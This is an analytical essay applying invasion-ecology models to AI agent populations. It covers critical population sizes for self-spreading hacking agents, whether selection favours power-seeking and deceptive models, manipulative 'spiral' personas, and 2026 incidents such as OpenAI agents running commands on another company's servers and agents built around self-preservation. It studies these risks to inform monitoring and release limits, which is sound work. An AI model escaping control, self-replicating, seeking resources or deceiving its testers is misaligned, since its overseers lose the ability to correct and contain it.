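The same arithmetic applies to evidence that successful agents seek power. Suppose 2 per cent of agents establish themselves, and 85 per cent of these seek power, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. About 90 per cent of power-seeking agents would still fail, so finding the trait in most successful agents would not show that an agent with it will probably succeed. Power-seeking agents would nevertheless be about 29 times as likely to establish themselves as other agents (10.4 per cent against 0.36 per cent).

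## Numbers released and population thresholds

An agent that fails 99 times out of 100 can still become established if people release enough copies of it. The same is true of species. *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion* (Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn, 2005) proposed propagule pressure, the number of individuals released, as a key to why some introductions succeed and others fail, because few other explanations had held up across studies. Propagule pressure was also one of the three characteristics that met Hayes and Barry's standard for predicting establishment.

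### The evidence from introductions

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, pooled 96 estimates from 56 studies of plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. The average effect of the number released on establishment was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44, and it was positive in every subset of the data. A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in outcomes to other causes.

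The clearest figures come from 11 sets of experiments in which researchers founded populations of different sizes and recorded which ones lasted. Each tenfold increase in the number of founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. For example, if 10 founders have a 20 per cent chance of establishing, 100 founders have a chance of about 74 per cent. Most of the gain came between 10 and about 100 founders, and larger releases added little because the chance was already close to its maximum.

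The effect was smaller for plants, perhaps because many can reproduce without a partner. It was also smaller in studies that accounted for other variables, which may mean that the number released is partly a proxy for traits such as fecundity. The analysis covered only establishment, so it cannot show that releasing more individuals makes an established species spread farther.

In 2019 Moulton and Cropper argued that the records of bird introductions show no effect of the number of birds released on whether a population establishes. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* re-analysed the same 832 introductions and found a strong effect. Moulton and Cropper had miscalculated their margins of error, and one of their two tests covered only releases of 2 to 10 birds, a range in which success is always low. After accounting for species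 and location, each tenfold increase in numbers multiplied the odds of establishment by about 2.6, well below the factor of 11 found in experiments. Numbers alone explained only about an eighth of the variation. One reason is that people released many birds in places that did not suit them, where releasing more could not help.

The number of birds released might also be a result of success, if people kept releasing the birds that were doing well. But the link between numbers and success also appears among birds that people released only once, and in experiments, where the researchers set the numbers in advance.

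### The release formula

The simplest model treats each individual as a separate chance to found a lasting population. If each one succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release of an agent has a 1 per cent chance of leading to establishment, 100 releases give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and 500 give a 99 per cent chance. An agent with better traits might have a 5 per cent chance per release, but if people release it only ten times, its overall chance is 40 per cent, lower than that of the worse agent released 100 times.

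When each release has a small chance of success (p), the result depends almost entirely on that chance multiplied by the number of releases (n), so doubling either has about the same effect. Whether numbers or traits explain more of the difference between agents depends on which varies more. For example, numbers would explain more if two agents differed fivefold in their ability to keep running, but customers started a million copies of one and a few hundred of the other.

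The formula works only if the attempts are independent and have the same odds. Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, tested it on dung beetles that Australia's national research organisation released between 1969 and 1984 to clear cattle dung from pastures. Releases of *Onthophagus gazella* ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles, but the number hardly mattered because the outcome depended on climate. All 37 releases failed where the wettest quarter of the year averaged below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25°C. Numbers did matter for *Onitis alexis*, and each beetle had a chance of about 0.0019 of founding a population. At that rate, the formula gives 60 beetles an 11 per cent chance and 1,000 beetles 85 per cent.

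Copies of one AI agent may behave more like the first beetle. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent has a flaw that stops every copy, and that without the flaw each copy succeeds 2 per cent of the time. The average chance per copy is still 1 per cent, but 500 copies now have only a 50 per cent chance of establishment, instead of the 99 per cent they would have if they failed independently. Fifty copies of each of ten different agents, with unrelated flaws, would have a 98 per cent chance that at least one became established. Ecologists call the number of species released *colonization pressure*, and *The more you introduce the more you get*, by Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn, distinguishes it from the number of individuals released.

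A larger release mainly protects a population against a run of unlucky deaths, while repeated releases mainly protect it against bad conditions at one time or place (Simberloff, 2009, *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*). For example, a thousand copies of an agent may all fail if they start on the day a cloud provider closes a loophole, whereas ten copies released each week for two years would meet the same defences in many different states.

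Too many introductions can also slow an invasion. In a simulation by Travis (2005), species invaded fastest with an intermediate number of introductions, because a very large number slowed their adaptation to local conditions. This effect is less likely among AI agents because they do not interbreed, but newcomers could have a similar effect if agents routinely overwrote one another's instructions or code.

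### The Allee threshold

The release formula leaves out any help that individuals give one another. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. When individuals do better as their population grows, ecologists now call it an *Allee effect*. If the effect is strong enough, there is an *Allee threshold*, a population size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows.

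Predators can create such a threshold even if their prey do not cooperate. The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter on invasions through ships' ballast water, describes a study of water fleas and the midge larvae that eat them. A larva needs time to handle each flea, so a few larvae can eat most of a small population but only a small share of a large one. The researchers measured predation rates in the laboratory and used them in a simulation, where predation made small founding populations much more likely to fail.

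In an invented example, births exceed deaths from other causes by 20 per cent a day, and the larvae eat a share of the fleas equal to 0.5 / (1 + 0.05N) a day, where N is the number of fleas. The larvae eat 33 per cent a day when there are 10 fleas, so the population shrinks, but only 8 per cent when there are 100, so it grows. The threshold is 30 fleas, where the larvae eat exactly 20 per cent a day.

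Scarcity of mates can have the same effect, for example in Chinese mitten crabs. The National Academies caution that Allee effects have been hard to document, though they seem logical.

Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, developed a way to estimate the chance of establishment that allows for Allee effects. One way to write their curve is

chance of establishment = 1 − e^(−(n/s)^c)

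Here s sets the scale, and c is 1 without an Allee effect and more than 1 with one. If s is 100, a release of 100 individuals has a 63 per cent chance of establishing, whatever the value of c. A release of 10 has a 9.5 per cent chance if c is 1, but only a 1 per cent chance if c is 2.

An Allee effect therefore changes the best way to divide a release. Without one, ten separate releases of 10 individuals are as likely to succeed as one release of 100. With an Allee effect where c is 2, the ten small releases together have only a 9.5 per cent chance of succeeding. Sinclair and Arnott, in *Strength in size not numbers*, likewise found that in sexually reproducing populations the size of each release mattered more than the number of releases.

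### A model of AI-agent populations

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the same idea to agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. They count an AI system as a member of the population if it is active and can help add members. A controller and its subagents count as one member. Agents can add members by starting new copies with stolen access keys, installing a freely available model on a hijacked machine, or recruiting a system that is already running. The population loses members when they run out of computing budget, lose access, or get shut down.

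First, let every agent work alone. In each round, an agent succeeds in adding others with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. If τ is the length of a round, the population N changes at the rate

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Growth depends on whether κq is greater than μ, regardless of N. If a success adds one agent on average, agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of them disappear each round, the population shrinks by about 10 per cent a round whether it starts with 16 agents or 16,000.

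Now let all the agents work together on one attempt per round. The chance of success, p(N), then depends on how many there are:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Looking one step deeper multiplies the number of paths to explore, and solves a fixed share of the cases that were still unsolved. A larger group can explore more paths, so each doubling of the group removes the same share of the remaining failures:

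p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of a known size N₀, and β, the *collaboration gain*, measures how much extra agents help. The population stops shrinking when p(N) reaches μ/κ, which gives a critical size of

N(critical) = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the main example, a laboratory finds that a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but growth requires a success rate of 20 per cent. The collaboration gain is only 0.035, so doubling the group cuts its failure rate by 2.4 per cent, from 90 to about 88 per cent. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The table applies these figures, assuming as before that a success adds one agent per member and that 20 per cent of agents disappear each round.

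| Agents working together | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Change in population per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | −4% |
| 463 | 20% | none |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |

The agents are equally capable in every row. A laboratory that tested 16 of them would find that the group dies out, but would be wrong to conclude that a larger group would also die out. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled settings, measure how hacking success changes with group size, and re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models.

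### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The model assumes that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the existing population. This is plausible if one discovery, such as a flaw in widely used software, lets every agent set up others at once. It is less plausible if a success yields one server with room for a fixed number of agents. If each success added 16 agents regardless of population size, a population that lost 20 per cent of its members each round could never grow beyond 80, because at that size it would lose 16 a round.

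The share of agents lost is also constant, although a large population is easier to notice. If losses rose to 30 per cent a round by the time 10,000 agents were running, the population would shrink at that size, because only 28 per cent of its attempts succeed. Like the midge larvae, however, security staff who can investigate only a few dozen agents a day would remove a smaller share of a larger population. That would create an Allee threshold even among agents that never cooperated.

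Another assumption is that computers, access keys and recruits never run short. Scarcity limits how large a population can become, and if it begins early, it can also raise the critical size. If each success added 0.8 agents per member instead of 1, the critical size in the example would rise from 463 to about 2,900. The formula raises a ratio to the power of 1/β, here about 29, so small errors in the inputs cause very large errors in the result.

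Finally, the main version assumes that pooled work grows in proportion to the number of agents. Agents that duplicate one another's work or wait for a shared coordinator would do less. Crawley and Tanaka tried several alternatives with the other numbers unchanged:

| How pooled work changes with group size | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents | Above about 463 |
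| More slowly than the number of agents | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off in large groups | Above about 550 |
| Rises, then falls as agents get in one another's way | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

If work levels off and the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, no population grows. Crawley and Tanaka estimated the real gain by fitting their curve to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing working attacks on known software flaws. The gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With these two values, the main example gives critical sizes of about 1,780 and 88, respectively. This evidence is thin, because each fit uses only three data points and the test did not ask agents to add others to their group.

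The equations also describe average growth and leave out luck. A group slightly above the critical size could still die out after a few bad rounds, and one slightly below could grow past it after a few good ones. With many small groups, there would be many chances for one to grow past it, as in the release formula.

Crawley and Tanaka say that their model predicts a threshold but does not show that real populations of agents are near one. Testing whether they are would require data on much larger groups. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, while its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

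### When numbers make a trait look useful

Ecologists have often explained the success of species without asking how many individuals people released. Charles Darwin noticed that many European species had spread in New Zealand while hardly any southern-hemisphere species had gone wild in Europe, and inferred that British species ranked higher than New Zealand's. Colautti (2003), in a thesis also titled *Propagule pressure*, objects that Darwin had not seriously considered the simpler explanation that people may have carried far more species from Britain to New Zealand than the other way.

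More recent studies have often left out the number of individuals introduced too. *Propagule pressure* (Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac, 2006) reviewed 79 studies of the traits of successful invaders and found that only 13 considered this number. Across studies of invaders and of the habitats they invade, 55 of the 64 comparisons that examined numbers linked larger numbers to success, and none found the opposite. The paper uses the term *propagule bias* for cases in which a trait appears to cause success only because people introduced species with that trait more often.

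One example is the flowering rush, a water plant that has spread around the Great Lakes. The widespread form seems to owe its range to how often people introduced it. It has larger flowers than a form with a smaller range, but they probably don't explain its spread because it produces very few viable seeds.

Counting failed agents is not enough to avoid this bias. Suppose half of a large number of agent versions seek power, and every copy of every version has the same 0.1 per cent chance of establishing itself. If people run 1,000 copies of each power-seeking version and 100 copies of each of the others, about 63 per cent of the power-seeking versions and 10 per cent of the others will become established. Someone comparing versions would conclude that power-seeking made success more than six times as likely, although it made no difference.

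A researcher who knew the number of copies of each version, n, could correct the mistake. If a share P of versions succeeds and copies succeed or fail independently, each copy's chance of success is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). This is 0.1 per cent for both kinds. Developers and cloud providers could often supply n from their records, whereas ecologists usually have to estimate it from old shipping lists or plant catalogues.

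If agents cooperate, the total number of copies is not enough to predict whether they will persist. Five hundred copies run by 500 unconnected customers may each have to survive alone, while 500 copies run by one company may share discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did on a message board before the attack on Hugging Face. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the connected group could grow while an unconnected group of identical agents died out. Who released the agents and whether they could communicate would then explain the outcome better than any trait of a single agent.

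Traits still matter, especially near a threshold. If the 16 agents in that example succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90, so a group of 200 would grow instead of shrinking. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* reports that both the number of arrivals and a particular set of traits affected which plants invaded a simulated community. Raising arrivals to 100 individuals a year brought no further increase in successful invasions. Once every kind of agent arrives in large numbers, differences in traits should likewise explain more of the outcome.

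Traits can also affect how many copies of an agent people start. People run more copies of agents they find useful, much as some animals spread widely because they live well alongside people. If a trait doubles the number of copies started but leaves each copy's chance unchanged, it roughly doubles the overall chance of establishment, as long as that chance is small. Researchers who corrected for the number of copies would find no effect of the trait, while those who didn't would find a large effect but might mistake its cause. They would need to measure the trait's effect on the number of copies people start separately from its effect on what each copy can do without people.

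## Selection by people and selection without them

People start nearly all the copies of AI agents that run today and decide which versions to keep. The argument about selection in open environments holds only if this changes, so that an agent's surroundings, rather than anyone's choices, determine how many descendants it leaves. How likely that is depends on how firmly people control the reproduction of AI systems and what they select for while they do.

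### Domesticated and feral populations

Biologists usually call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it has escaped that control. By this definition house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich apply the definition to AI. For them, a system is domesticated while people decide which versions to copy, alter and discard, and feral when it copies itself without supervision, as a computer virus does.

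Müller and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between their breeder and ecosystem scenarios, except that in the breeder scenario people also set the criteria for success. Control over copying doesn't always go with control over the criteria. Nobody set a score for the self-copying programs in Tierra, yet all of them stayed on a researcher's computer. Selection can therefore happen without human criteria even when no program has escaped.

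Systems that improve themselves are harder to classify. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues regard the method as moving closer to the ecosystem scenario because the agents also get better at rewriting their own code. Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose the problems, and scores on those problems largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right that people set the criteria, but the researchers do not design each new version, so they can still be surprised by what scores well.

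A reader of Boudry's essay distinguished feral animals from wild ones. Wolves are wild because people never controlled their breeding, whereas feral dogs descend from pets, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Any AI agent that escaped human control would be feral and would start with whatever traits its developers had given it. How long those traits would last is a separate question. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite occasionally and pigs still struggle against slaughter, because breeders only partly overwrote the traits their wild ancestors had evolved. An AI model has no wild ancestors, but it has learned from much human writing about people who lie, scheme and fight for their lives.

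### How Darwinian the evolution of AI is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which dog breeding also meets. They argue that Hendrycks starts from this broad definition but draws conclusions that follow only from a narrower one, in which nobody guides the process.

To separate the two, they use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as a design changes, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals that pass on small, random variations to their young are close to the standard case. Empires are marginal cases because they grow and shrink without having offspring, and so are most computer viruses because they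 copy themselves but do not mutate.

AI development differs from evolution in nature in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, so separate lineages merge. They also replace whole designs at once, whereas animals evolve in small steps. And people choose which variants survive, and they can look ahead. Boudry and Friederich consider this the most important difference, because the traits that succeed then depend on what those people want. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so most dogs are meek. AI companies likewise retrain chatbots that insult or endanger their users.

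Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would control their reproduction completely.

They also doubt that feral AI systems would evolve blindly, since an intelligent system could plan its own successors. But selection could still act on planned successors. Companies plan their products carefully, and many of them still fail for reasons the planners did not foresee. If thousands of feral agents each designed successors according to their own criteria, the agents whose criteria happened to yield the most copies would become common, however carefully each had planned.

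On markets, Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks with the history of aviation and nuclear power, two other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators will struggle to list all the ways AI can fail, because it has far more uses than a reactor. They also concede that engineers understand reactors much better than they understand trained models.

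Customers can also punish an unsafe airline more easily than they can punish power-seeking software, because air crashes are widely reported and investigators can usually find the cause. A company whose agent quietly collects more access than it needs may notice only that the work gets done faster.

### The exchange in PNAS

The April 2026 paper by Müller and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) criticised the comparison with domestic animals. Boudry responded with a commentary in the same journal, and the three scientists replied in July. Boudry then answered their reply in *What Does AI Want?*, published on his own website.

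They disagree mainly about intelligence. A figure in the April paper contrasts farm breeding with AI development. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait affects whether people can control the animal or plant. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and selecting for it may erode the control that makes selection possible. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that these programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control.

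But a chess program can act only on a chessboard. When developers select agents for their skill at finding software flaws, they select for the skill an agent would need to leave a sandbox. Selection for ability therefore makes loss of control more feasible, even if Boudry is right that it does not create a drive to escape.

The result also depends on what else developers select for. Suppose they test 100 agents, of which 50 are hard to control, and keep the 50 most capable. If 30 of those are hard to control, the share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, although nobody wanted it to. If safety tests then remove half of the 30, leaving 15 alongside 20 controllable agents, the share falls to 43 per cent. To keep the share from rising above the original 50 per cent, the tests must catch at least a third of the 30. Nobody knows the real figures, and neither side in the exchange offers an estimate.

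Müller and colleagues argue in their July reply that breeders of complex AI systems can judge only outward behaviour, so such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. If that model carries out ten million tasks a day, it would cause about 100 disasters a day.

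Boudry answers that all breeders worked this way until recently. For millennia they chose dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich admit that it sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. The precedent is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, which breeders saw every day, but much less so about rare failures. A bad potato variety spreads only as fast as people plant it, while a flawed model can be running in millions of places within a day of its release.

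Müller and colleagues also object that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, and selection continues after release. Social media platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention, and attackers may favour versions good at breaking into computers, even if the original developer selected for docility. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks adds in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that every new model increases the variation on which selection can act.

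Boudry replies that people have nearly always bred plants and animals this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without much thought. They wanted different things, so dogs became more varied. If somebody breeds a manipulative chatbot for profit, he argues, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette.

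Variety among the groups that breed AI systems makes it less likely that all the systems will develop the same dangerous trait, unless most of the groups want something that brings the trait with it. But having more groups also makes it more likely that at least one of them releases a self-copying agent, just as repeated introductions make a species more likely to establish itself.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues write that AI systems already deceive people, which makes it hard to select the safe ones. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. He says they continue a story the way human writing suggests, and that whether anyone believes a model's lie has no effect on its future copies. He adds that laboratories retrain models that behave badly, so deception lowers fitness.

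Developers release the versions that pass their tests, so a version that misleads its testers can end up with more copies than one that behaves just as badly but openly. The claim that nothing is at stake is therefore too strong. Boudry and Friederich anticipated a related objection, that an agent might hide its selfish aims to survive selection. They replied that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that natural selection could be responsible only if deception built up over many generations without provoking an effective response. This is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but natural selection can also spread a trait it did not create, including one that a model picked up from human writing.

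Boudry also rejects the appeal to the precautionary principle, because the principle ignores what people lose when they do without a technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that a narrower rule may make sense for catastrophic and irreversible risks, which leaves open whether evolving AI poses such a risk.

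Despite these disputes, Boudry supports the others' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or malice, and expects they would be hard to eradicate. But he does not expect a catastrophe, because defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Neither side believes the ecosystem scenario has begun, so the premise that people's choices will stop mattering is a forecast. For now, an agent spreads mainly through traits that make people want to copy it.

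### Species that live with people

Some animals have spread in a similar way. Jeschke and Strayer (2006) studied the 2,362 species of freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to the two continents in *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*. They tested 20 factors that might explain which species people introduced, which of those became established and which then spread. Propagule pressure and *human affiliation* were the strongest. A species is affiliated with humans if it lives with them as a domestic animal, as a pet or uninvited, like the house mouse.

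Human affiliation appeared to matter even after Jeschke and Strayer accounted for propagule pressure, so animals that live alongside people probably do not succeed just because people release many of them. A species that lives on human buildings, crops and rubbish will find much the same food and shelter on another continent. In Europe, ring-necked and monk parakeets have established themselves more readily where more people live. The size of the effect is less certain, because people do not record every pet that escapes, and the measured effect of living with people may partly reflect those unrecorded releases.

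People were much more likely to take game animals across the Atlantic than species that nobody hunts, but once there, game animals tended to be less likely to establish themselves and spread. Hunters' interest could lead people to transport a species without making it better suited to its new environment.

People can want an AI agent that is unable to look after itself, as they did with game animals. An agent that writes excellent advertising copy may have a million users and still stop as soon as its operator closes the account. The equivalent of the house mouse's advantage is the ability to use the email accounts, websites and payment systems that people have built everywhere. Developers are working hard on this ability because customers will pay for it. It makes an agent useful while people do the selecting, and it would also help a feral agent survive, since the agent would find the same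 systems wherever it ran. A docile agent developed for office work could therefore be better prepared for life without people than an aggressive one that lacked this ability.

### Which models people copy and modify

The best record of how people copy AI systems comes from Hugging Face, whose website hosts published models. Anyone can download a model there, *fine-tune* it (train it further), and publish the result with a link to its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these links to trace family trees among 1.86 million models.

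One tree began with a language model from IBM and contained 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children: five fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children, and one had many more descendants than the other. Across the site, fine-tuned models were far more likely to have descendants than compressed copies.

The models people use a lot are not always the ones they modify, so which model is most successful depends on how success is measured, as it does with invasive plants. The most downloaded model on the site detected explicit images, which is useful for moderating content. The model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images.

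Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions attached to related models and found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. If each child differed from its parent in a random tenth of its yes-or-no traits, parent and child would agree on 90 per cent of traits, but two siblings would agree on only about 82 per cent, because each would have its own changes. If all the children changed in the same way, siblings would agree completely while still differing from the parent. The finding suggests that people tend to modify models in the same direction.

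The licence changed between parent and child model in 15 per cent of about 320,000 cases, mostly from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one. Child models supported fewer languages than their parents and leaned towards English, and their documentation was on average about half as long. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the term for imperfect inheritance. They would be evidence of selection only if models with a given trait, such as a permissive licence, also left more descendants.

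The changes in licence support Müller and colleagues on one point, since a developer's conditions evidently do not always survive copying, even on a public website where anyone can see the change. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the terms too, including limits on use. When a descendant's licence differs, it most often has no such requirements. But people uploaded these models, which fits Boudry's picture of many breeders. The record does not settle whether those breeders favour docility, because Laufer and colleagues compared the models' licences, languages, tasks and documentation, not their behaviour.

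### Personas that users spread

Some chatbot personas, the characters that models play in conversations, have spread apparently without anyone planning it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for users who had come under a persona's influence. Many of the personas claimed to be conscious and wrote at length about spirals, so Lopez called them *spiral personas*. Lopez found almost no sign of the pattern before January 2025, and cases multiplied at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT.

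In a typical case, a user came to believe that a persona had "awakened" and began to post its writings online. Some users then helped it spread by publishing *seeds*, short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and *spores*, collections of text that let a particular persona reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Some manifestos were meant to get the ideas into the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30 per cent of cases led to some project of this kind.

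The personas vary, pass on traits through text and differ in how often people copy them, so selection can act on them. People make every copy, often at the persona's suggestion, but nobody controls the result. The users did not set out to breed a persona that spreads well, and nothing suggests that OpenAI did. Darwin called something similar *unconscious selection*, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. This is a middle case that the choice between human and natural selection leaves out.

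Lopez considers most of the personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs. One commenter objected that users may be acting out of misguided altruism towards what they believe is a conscious being in distress, and that any account of the spread has to explain why people choose to help. Lopez answered that a user's good motives do not make a persona any less parasitic. For predicting what will spread, however, it is more useful to ask why people help than whether the persona is parasitic. A plea for help will spread a persona only among people inclined to believe it, and Lopez found that mental illness, heavy drug use and an interest in mysticism were among the strongest predictors of who was affected.

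A persona's stated aims are also a poor guide to how it spreads. *Persona Parasitology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that a persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that people's choices have selected for aggressive spread.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and Lopez saw far less activity that month. One company's decision could weaken the whole population of personas, which no government can do with an invasive weed. But users who had grown attached to the model campaigned for it, and OpenAI brought it back within days, so the model persisted without copying itself or evading anyone.

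Lopez collected these cases by hand from public posts, without a comparison group or a count of the seeds that failed. The successes were probably rare. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so even 10,000 affected people would have been about one in 19,000.

### Telling when a system can evolve

Because people can lose control gradually, regulators need a way to tell how far a system has moved from breeding towards evolution on its own. Rana and Singh propose checking for their five properties in an "evolvability risk assessment". The table applies these properties to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the models on Hugging Face and the spiral personas.

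| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Models on Hugging Face | Spiral personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | Yes, within the experiment | No, people publish them | No, people copy the prompts |
| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, in code | Yes, in weights | Yes, in seeds and spores |
| Has a source of variation | A language model rewrites the code | People fine-tune and merge models | Users and chatbots write new prompts |
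| Faces selection | Scores on problems that people chose | What developers find useful | What users find moving or believable |
| Can reach the outside world | Not from its sandbox | Depends on who runs the model | Through its users' posts |

All three have inheritance, variation and selection, but none both copies itself and reaches the outside world on its own. Those two properties are therefore the most important to monitor, and an agent with its own cloud account and permission to start more agents could have both.

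Rana and Singh would make release conditional on fixed limits on these abilities. An agent would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would sign each variant so they could revoke it later, and they would have to show that it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. They would also keep lineage records of its prompts, memories, tools and model changes.

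Experience at Hugging Face suggests that such documentation takes deliberate effort to maintain. About a third of the models there have no description page, and about 30 per cent of derived models have pages whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can keep far better records and can enforce the revocation of a signature. Neither measure would stop a copy on a machine whose owner ignores signatures, so the proposed limits would work better against a gradual loss of control than against someone who releases an agent on purpose.

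## What AI agents acting in the open have done so far

In 2026 several groups of AI agents acted on the open internet, some because their developers sent them there and others because they got past restrictions. The table describes the best-documented cases using what ecologists record when a species is introduced: who released it, how many individuals there were, what they had to live on, how far they got and why they stopped.

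| Agents | Released by | Number | Resources | Furthest point reached | What stopped or limited them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLife | Researchers in Japan | 6 | $600 each, later $15 a day | Public accounts and a first sale | Income far below running costs |
| A bounty-hunting agent | A developer in Poland | 1 | $21.50 and a server | Paid work | Income far below running costs |
| iLands | The company PawLogic | Unknown | An internal budget | Emails asking strangers for work | Few or no customers |
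| Wiki agents | OpenAI | Unknown; 3,700 names | OpenAI's computing power | Messages on outside websites | Unknown; edits ended on 22 June |
| Hugging Face attackers | OpenAI | About 700 of tens of thousands launched | OpenAI's computing power | Commands run on another company's servers | A mass shutdown, then a lockout |

None of these agents became established, because a person or company was still paying for each one's computing power. They did keep going despite obstacles, but an agent can do this because its task requires it, because training made its model persistent, or because it descends from agents that outlasted others. Only the last of these would show selection over generations.

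### Agents told to pay their own way

The longest experiment began in Japan in late March. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each, long-term memory, and access to online services and payments. They assigned no task but built each agent around keeping itself going. Every call to the underlying model reduced the agent's balance, and they counted a balance of zero as death.

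No agent earned enough to replace what it spent. From 9 May the researchers paid the agents an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. One agent, called sami, depended on the researchers' money like the others, but Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a popular account from a thread on X, in which five agents ran out of money and sami supported itself.

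Around its 85th day, sami sold a book of its own essays to a stranger for $5, enough to run it for eight hours at $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first income any of the agents earned outside a task the researchers had assigned. But in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the blog samiopenlife, sami reported earning $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client. The $2,370 figure is doubtful because it is exactly 79 times a $30 daily budget, and a post from four days earlier, *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, gives the same total. The researchers' figures suggest sami spent about $1,100. On either figure, it earned no more than about 5 per cent of its costs.

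Part of the problem was that websites are built for people. Phone checks and puzzles meant to block bots kept the agents out, and several sites suspended sami's accounts. The agents also managed their budgets poorly at first. One used most of its daily budget waking every five minutes through the night and going back to sleep. Masumori and colleagues add that a model that is competent at solving the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it running.

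The agents' interest in surviving came largely from the researchers. The original software included an instruction that each agent was a personal assistant and should not pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April the researchers replaced this with a description of the agent as artificial life. Activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply, although the researchers made other changes during the run and cannot separate the effects. They saw no agent seize resources or try to escape containment, but people were monitoring the agents and could halt any of them.

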